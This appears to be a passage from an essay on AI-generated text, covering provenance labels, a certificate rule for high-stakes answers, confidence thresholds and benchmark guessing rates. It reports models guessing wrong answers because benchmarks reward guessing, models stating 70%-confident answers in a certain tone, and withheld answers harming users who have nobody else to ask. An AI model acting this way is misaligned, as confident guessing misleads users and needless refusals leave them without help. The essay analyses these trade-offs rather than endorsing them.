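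*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared 100 newspaper articles that AI had probably written with 100 that people had probably written, all picked out by detection software. Hand checks found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI group and 5% of the human group. (The 5% isn't comparable with the 61% of stories in which Maier's sources found errors, because those sources were checking facts about themselves.) Many articles like these might well qualify for the EU exemption, because newspapers have editors who are responsible for what they print, but nobody knows how many of these articles an editor had checked.

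### A signed falsehood and an unsigned truth

A photographer could take a picture of a street flooded by a burst pipe and post it as proof that the river has broken its banks. If the hash matches, the signature is good and the camera's maker is on the list, the record passes every check even though the claim is false. The same could happen if someone pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood. Meanwhile, a resident's photo of a real river flood, taken with an old phone, would have no credentials. C2PA says that checking a record shows only whether it is well formed, untampered with and from a listed signer, not whether the statements in it are true.

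Provenance can still expose certain falsehoods. If someone reposts the photo two years later as today's news, the timestamp shows that it is old. A credential is also decent evidence that a picture came from a camera, and a street that looks flooded in a camera's picture usually was flooded.

With text, knowing that a person typed a sentence adds very little evidence that it is true, because a person can type "the street is flooded" just as easily when the street is dry. A signature on every chatbot answer does not help readers tell which answers are right, and neither does a link on every answer. Signatures on text are more useful against impersonation, because someone who copies a newspaper's logo onto an invented article still cannot sign it with the newspaper's private key.

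### How labels affect belief

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people were more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. They attribute this to readers assuming that AI wrote the headlines entirely. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels made content seem less accurate, but had limited other effects.

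*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes several other experiments with similar results. In 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it, because they saw the work as less legitimate. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled as AI-generated. Even before language models, readers preferred news articles they thought a person had written, including when the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility with people who didn't know the origin.

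Some of this distrust is reasonable if the newspaper figures are roughly right. Readers can't tell which headlines are true, so the drop for true headlines doesn't show that they are making a mistake. But accuracy can't explain the fall in ratings for identical paintings. Some people seem to prefer human work, and a label on a factual article may trigger that preference too.

The exemption in Article 50 may make the labels less misleading than the ones in these experiments. Publishers have to disclose AI text only when nobody has reviewed it or taken responsibility for it, and in that case readers who assume AI did everything are roughly correct. The label would mislead readers if cautious publishers also put it on articles that an editor has checked line by line. One possible solution is to replace the single label with something more detailed, and *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes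 showing how much provenance information a piece of content has.

Labels also affect publishers' incentives. A publisher who discloses AI use loses some of its readers' trust, while a competitor who says nothing keeps it. The exemption lets both have someone review the text instead. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether the reviewer checks the facts or just clicks "approve".

### What readers make of a missing label

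If people learn to look for labels, they may believe unlabelled content more than they should. The best-known evidence for this comes from warnings about false news, not AI labels. *The implied truth effect*, cited in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found that putting warnings on some fake headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. AI labels could have a similar effect, though perhaps a weaker one, because a warning that a headline is false gives readers a much stronger reason to reject it than a note about who wrote it.

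Some extra trust in unlabelled content would be justified, but how much depends on the share of AI content that is labelled. Suppose a model wrote 300 of 1,000 news articles, and that 41% of its articles and 5% of those by people contain a hallucinated claim, as in the newspaper study. If every AI article has a label, only 5% of the unlabelled articles contain a hallucinated claim. But if publishers label just 100 of the 300, the remaining 900 include 82 such articles by the model and 35 by people, which is 13% of the total. A reader who takes the missing label as a sign of human authorship will expect 5%, less than half the actual rate.

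Anyone who wants to deceive people can run an open model on a private computer and leave out the label. A labelling rule that only honest publishers follow will therefore tend to leave the worst articles looking as if a person wrote them.

### Labelling only machines, or signing everything

One response is to stop labelling machine output and instead ask everyone to attach signed credentials, including cameras, newspapers and chatbots. This would hold people and machines to the same standard. Readers would treat anything without credentials as being of unknown origin, so a deceiver would gain nothing by leaving them out.

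As more people sign their photos, readers have more reason to doubt honest people who can't or won't. Suppose 90% of the flood photos on a website are genuine, and no fake ever gets a camera's credentials. If only a fifth of the genuine photos have credentials, a photo without them is about 88% likely to be genuine. If 95% of the genuine photos have them, a photo without them is only about 31% likely to be genuine. A resident whose old phone can't sign photos becomes less credible even though she has done nothing differently, and so does a witness who leaves no record because the police might trace it.

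Signing everything also gives a lot of power to whoever maintains the lists of trusted signers. C2PA reduces this problem by letting checking software accept lists besides C2PA's own, though most people will presumably keep the default.

Labelling only machine output is much easier than labelling human writing too, because the software that generates a text can mark it automatically, whereas billions of people would need new devices or new habits to sign theirs. Evans and colleagues made a similar argument for holding AI to stricter standards of truth. It is more convincing for labels, because companies already know how to add a mark but don't yet know how to build a system that is never wrong. The label is also useful when readers have other information about machines, such as error rates from an audit. It adds the least for someone asking a chatbot a question, since she already knows she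 is talking to a machine.

Article 50 and Content Credentials can work side by side, and probably should. Marks on machine output help readers and platforms recognize machine-written text after it leaves the chatbot, and optional signatures let a newspaper prove that an article is its own. Readers would have to count a signature in a photo's favour without counting a missing one seriously against it. That is reasonable for now, because most genuine photos have no credentials. If nearly all honest people began signing their photos, the resident with the old phone would come under suspicion for not doing so.

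## Letting machines assert only what they can certify, and what that costs

A label can show that a machine wrote a sentence, but not that the machine had good grounds for it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule for high-stakes subjects, where an answer can affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. On these subjects, a machine would not be allowed to say yes or no unless it could show its grounds first.

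In Jülich's main example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when he leased out public oil reserves. The chatbot may answer yes or no only if it has a certificate for that answer. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined", even if it is 97% sure.

### What a certificate has to do

A certificate is a record that states the claim, the evidence that settles it, the assumptions behind it, the cases it covers, the relevant dates and where everything came from. It has to meet three conditions:

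a) An auditor can check it. The company that runs the chatbot can't simply vouch for it.

b) It fits the case. A genuine report about a different lease by the same secretary proves nothing about this one. People must also have a way to challenge the certificate.

c) Its evidence settles the claim under rules that the operator declared in advance. A real and relevant source isn't enough if it leaves the question open.

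The declared rules, which Jülich calls the deployment contract, specify what counts as corruption, which records count as evidence, how large a payment has to be, and how long the system may search.

If the system finds a good certificate for only one side, it states that side. If it finds none, or one for each side, it returns "Undetermined" with a reason. The reason may be that evidence is missing, a certificate fails one of the conditions, a numerical estimate is too loose, the search ran out of time, or the certificates conflict. Giving the reason is useful because different problems call for different remedies; more computing time, for example, won't help if the bank records are missing.

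The chatbot may say no only if it has a certificate that rules out every way the secretary could have met the definition of corruption, and a lack of evidence for corruption isn't enough.

### The oil leases

Jülich works through the corruption question at two dates, before and after a congressional committee reports:

| Condition for "serious corruption" | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
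| He held the office | Official records show it | Official records show it |
| He granted the leases | Official records show it | Official records show it |
| He received the payments | Records incomplete | Subpoenaed records show it |
| The leases were below market value | No valuation | A valuation shows it |
| The payments came to at least $500,000 | $300,000 to $800,000 | $760,000 to $840,000 |
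| He gave the leases in exchange for the payments | No official finding | The committee found that he did |

Before the report, the chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. The midpoint of the first valuation is $550,000, so a system relying on its best estimate would have treated the payment condition as met. After the report, the chatbot says that the secretary's conduct meets the declared standard and gives its main grounds. A citizen who accepts all the evidence can still ask who chose $500,000 and why, which is a large part of what Jülich wants from the rule.

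A newspaper with two good sources could have published the accusation months earlier and defended it afterwards. In Jülich's story, a journalist's report comes before the inquiry, so if journalists had to follow the same rule, the inquiry might never have happened. The chatbot can at least report whatever parts of the record it can certify.

Jülich justifies the difference by pointing out that journalists are usually identifiable people who answer for their mistakes through corrections, lawsuits and reputation, while a machine's verdict may reach the public without anyone clearly answerable for it. The same reason applies to an anonymous pamphlet. It is a good reason when people ask a general-purpose chatbot, but weaker when a newspaper runs the chatbot and accepts liability for it.

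The rule also makes the chatbot depend on the committee. Jülich concedes that if the secretary's enemies controlled the committee, its false finding could still qualify as evidence, and the chatbot would repeat it with a certificate attached. The certificate shows people which finding the chatbot relied on, but somebody else has to discover that it is corrupt.

### The connection with Brouwer

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that mathematicians may say that a number with some property exists only if they can construct one. He also rejected the general assumption that every mathematical statement is either true or false, even if no one can show which. For example, he wouldn't have accepted "either the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π, or it doesn't" without a proof of one side or a method certain to produce one.

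Jülich adopts Brouwer's demand that assertions have grounds, but not his view of truth. The secretary either took bribes or didn't, and "Undetermined" means only that the chatbot isn't entitled to say which.

Jülich also proves a small theorem. If a system gives a certified yes or no to every question in its scope, then it contains a method that can settle all of those questions. The proof takes only a few lines because guaranteeing such answers is nearly the same as having the method. The theorem is still useful for checking advertising claims. A company that promises a verified answer every time must either have such a method or be taking a shortcut, for example by issuing verdicts without certificates, treating a lack of proof as disproof, or excluding the hard questions from its scope. A fall in the number of "Undetermined" answers could therefore mean that the company found more evidence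 or that it stopped accepting difficult questions.

### When a guess pays

Certificates suit questions that official records can settle, but people ask chatbots about many other things. For those, a developer can require the model to reach a certain level of confidence before it answers.

Most current tests reward models for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

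Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

Answering beats "I don't know" when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1−t gives p(1−t) > (1−p)t, and cancelling the pt on both sides leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

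Other point schemes also imply a confidence threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that offers a model 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected score when p − (1−p) > 0.4, where p is the model's probability of being right, so the model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 1,000 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 95% for 500 of them, 80% for 200, 60% for another 200 and 30% for the last 100.

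| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 785 | 215 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 755 | 145 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 635 | 65 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 475 | 25 | 310 |

Each step up the table of thresholds loses more right answers per mistake prevented than the one before. Going from no threshold to 0.5 prevents 70 mistakes and loses 30 right answers, which is a good trade-off. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 loses 1.5 right answers for every mistake it prevents, and going from 0.75 to 0.9 loses four. That last step is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but hardly for pub quiz questions.

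The results also depend on calibration. If answers the model assigns 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, the threshold of 0.9 lets through 75 wrong answers instead of 25, and users cannot tell that anything has changed.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. This measures how often a model gives an answer when it doesn't have the right one, rather than how often its answers are wrong.

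Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October 2026 version of the test, at 68%. Its net score, the right answers minus the wrong ones per 100 questions, was 46, so it must have got about 22 wrong. Its guessing rate, the share of questions it didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, was therefore roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a guessing rate of 11%, which implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

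Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than Carbon. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%.

The lowest guessing rate was Gemini 4 Argon's, at 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, so high accuracy doesn't stop a model from guessing when it lacks the answer. These figures cover only models, so they can't show whether people would guess less.

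Developers can reduce guessing without losing right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had cut the guessing rate from 92% to 51% while slightly raising accuracy. The trade-off in the table of thresholds applies to a single model, and a better model can both answer more questions correctly and better identify those it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark began in November 2025, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a version without many of the easiest questions.

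Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream tests, not just specialist ones, to stop rewarding guesses, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the benchmark among the nine evaluations in the firm's main index, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that a lower hallucination rate helped that model catch up with GPT-6 Astra.

### What people do after "I don't know"

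The harm from withholding a right answer depends on what the user does instead. Suppose a woman asks a machine late at night whether she can take a painkiller with her blood-pressure pill, and it doesn't give her an answer. She will have a bad night if she is willing to wait until the pharmacy opens, but if she is in so much pain that she will take something anyway, she has to guess whether it is safe.

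In the invented set, the model withholds 300 answers at a threshold of 0.75, and 150 of them would have been right. If everyone who gets a refusal asks a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, 285 of them get the right answer. If they all guess instead and are right 40% of the time, only 120 do, which is 30 fewer than if the model had answered all 300. In that case, it would be better for the model to answer the 200 questions on which it is 60% sure and leave the other 100 to the users, because 160 people would then get the right answer.

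If someone will act whether or not the model answers, it should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. High stakes don't raise this threshold, because her own wrong guess would do just as much harm. They do raise it for someone who can safely wait. Limiting the model to what it can certify therefore probably does a lot of harm to a patient who has nobody else to ask, but little to one whose sister is a doctor. Patients with nobody else to ask are also the least able to notice a mistake, so the model's accuracy matters more for them.

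Under Jülich's rule, the woman might still get her answer, because a lookup in an official register can be enough for a certificate. Many other people would have to wait. Jülich's example is a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline while its system returns "Undetermined". The office still has to choose between delaying, passing the case to a senior official and giving the claimant the benefit of the doubt. People with patchy records would probably get "Undetermined" more often, and so face more delay and suspicion. Jülich wants operators to track how often each group gets it and to guarantee a quick route to a human decision.

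Checking the evidence also costs money. Rashkin's annotators needed about four minutes for a news summary, and at that rate 1,000 certificates would take about 67 hours. One certificate for a common pair of drugs can serve a million people, while one for a rare combination may serve a single patient. A company watching its costs would therefore certify the common pair first, and people with unusual illnesses would get most of the refusals.

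A refusal can harm someone who never asked anything. If a chatbot keeps answering "Undetermined" when people ask whether the secretary is corrupt, they may start to think he is. An innocent secretary could be stuck with that answer for years, since a denial has to rule out every possible bribe. Jülich would also let people ask about specific allegations, such as whether the secretary took a particular payment for a particular lease, because records can refute those much more easily.

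### Calibrated answers in a confident tone

An uncertain answer with a warning may help the woman with the painkiller more than a refusal would, but the warning has to appear in the words she reads. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that a perfectly calibrated model can still mislead people by its tone, because its confidence is a number inside the system that users never see.

In one of DeVilling's examples, a model is 70% sure of each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so anyone who believes the answers is wrong 30% of the time without any warning. DeVilling blames training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer fluent, complete answers to hedged ones. The paper reports no experiment of its own on this.

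DeVilling compares the model to a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and tells the patient "You definitely have X". The doctor is at fault too, so DeVilling is holding machines to a standard that people already apply to each other.

A confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.75, users in the invented example see 700 answers in the same confident tone, though 500 of them are right 95% of the time and the other 200 only 80% of the time.

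DeVilling would have models match their wording to their confidence, with plain statements above 90%, a qualification between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below 60%. Suppose the model in the example states 500 answers plainly, puts "probably" in front of 400 and declines to answer the last 100. Users get 755 right answers and 145 wrong ones, 120 of which are marked "probably". A strict threshold of 0.9 would leave the same 25 unmarked mistakes but give users 280 fewer right answers. Adding "probably" works only if users take it into account, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people do respond to such wording.

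Hedging can also go too far. If the model puts "probably" in front of all 1,000 answers, the word no longer separates the answers that are right 95% of the time from those that are right 30% of the time. A company worried about lawsuits may well prefer such blanket hedging. To catch both faults, DeVilling suggests dividing the confidence of the wording by the strength of the evidence. A ratio far above 1 indicates overclaiming, and one far below 1 indicates needless hedging. DeVilling admits that measuring the strength of the evidence is still an unsolved problem.

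### One threshold or several

A single threshold for every question is easy to state and test. Kalai and colleagues think a penalty matching the real harm of a mistake would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

However, applying one threshold to every question withholds many right answers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are about medicines and the other 800 are trivia, with the same mix of confidence in each group. A threshold of 0.9 for everything gives 25 wrong answers and withholds 310 right ones. A threshold of 0.9 for medicines and 0.5 for trivia gives 121 wrong answers and withholds 86 right ones. Either way, 5 of the wrong answers are about medicines. The uniform threshold therefore withholds 224 more right answers to prevent 96 mistakes about trivia.

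People already adjust their standards to the stakes, as the waiter does for a diner with a nut allergy. A rule for machines that does the same is therefore closer to the human standard than a uniform rule.

Whether the user can check the answer matters as much as the subject. A programmer who asks for a line of code can run it and see right away whether it works. If a wrong answer harms her a tenth as much as a right one helps her, the penalty in the scoring rule should be 0.1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 9%, so a guess is almost always better for her than a refusal. Links let other users check answers only if they open them, and Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources didn't make people significantly more likely to check.

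Even within medicine, a single evidential threshold can't suit both reassurance and warnings, because telling someone that their chest pain is harmless should require stronger evidence than telling them to call an ambulance.

Models may soon be able to follow variable thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train a model to follow a confidence target in the prompt did not make it behave differently for different targets, and presents a method meant to fix this. The harder problem is recognizing the stakes. Someone who asks how much paracetamol is safe in a day may be writing a crime novel or about to take the drug, and the question looks the same. The chatbot could take a few seconds to ask why they want to know, as a pharmacist would.

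When the person asking also bears the risk, she can reasonably choose the threshold herself, and someone with no doctor nearby may sensibly choose a low one. The citizen asking about corruption can't reasonably make that choice alone, because the secretary would suffer most of the harm from a wrong answer and had no say in the risk. Jülich's rule makes the most sense for accusations like this, where human speakers also face stricter rules than usual because someone they falsely accuse can sue them.
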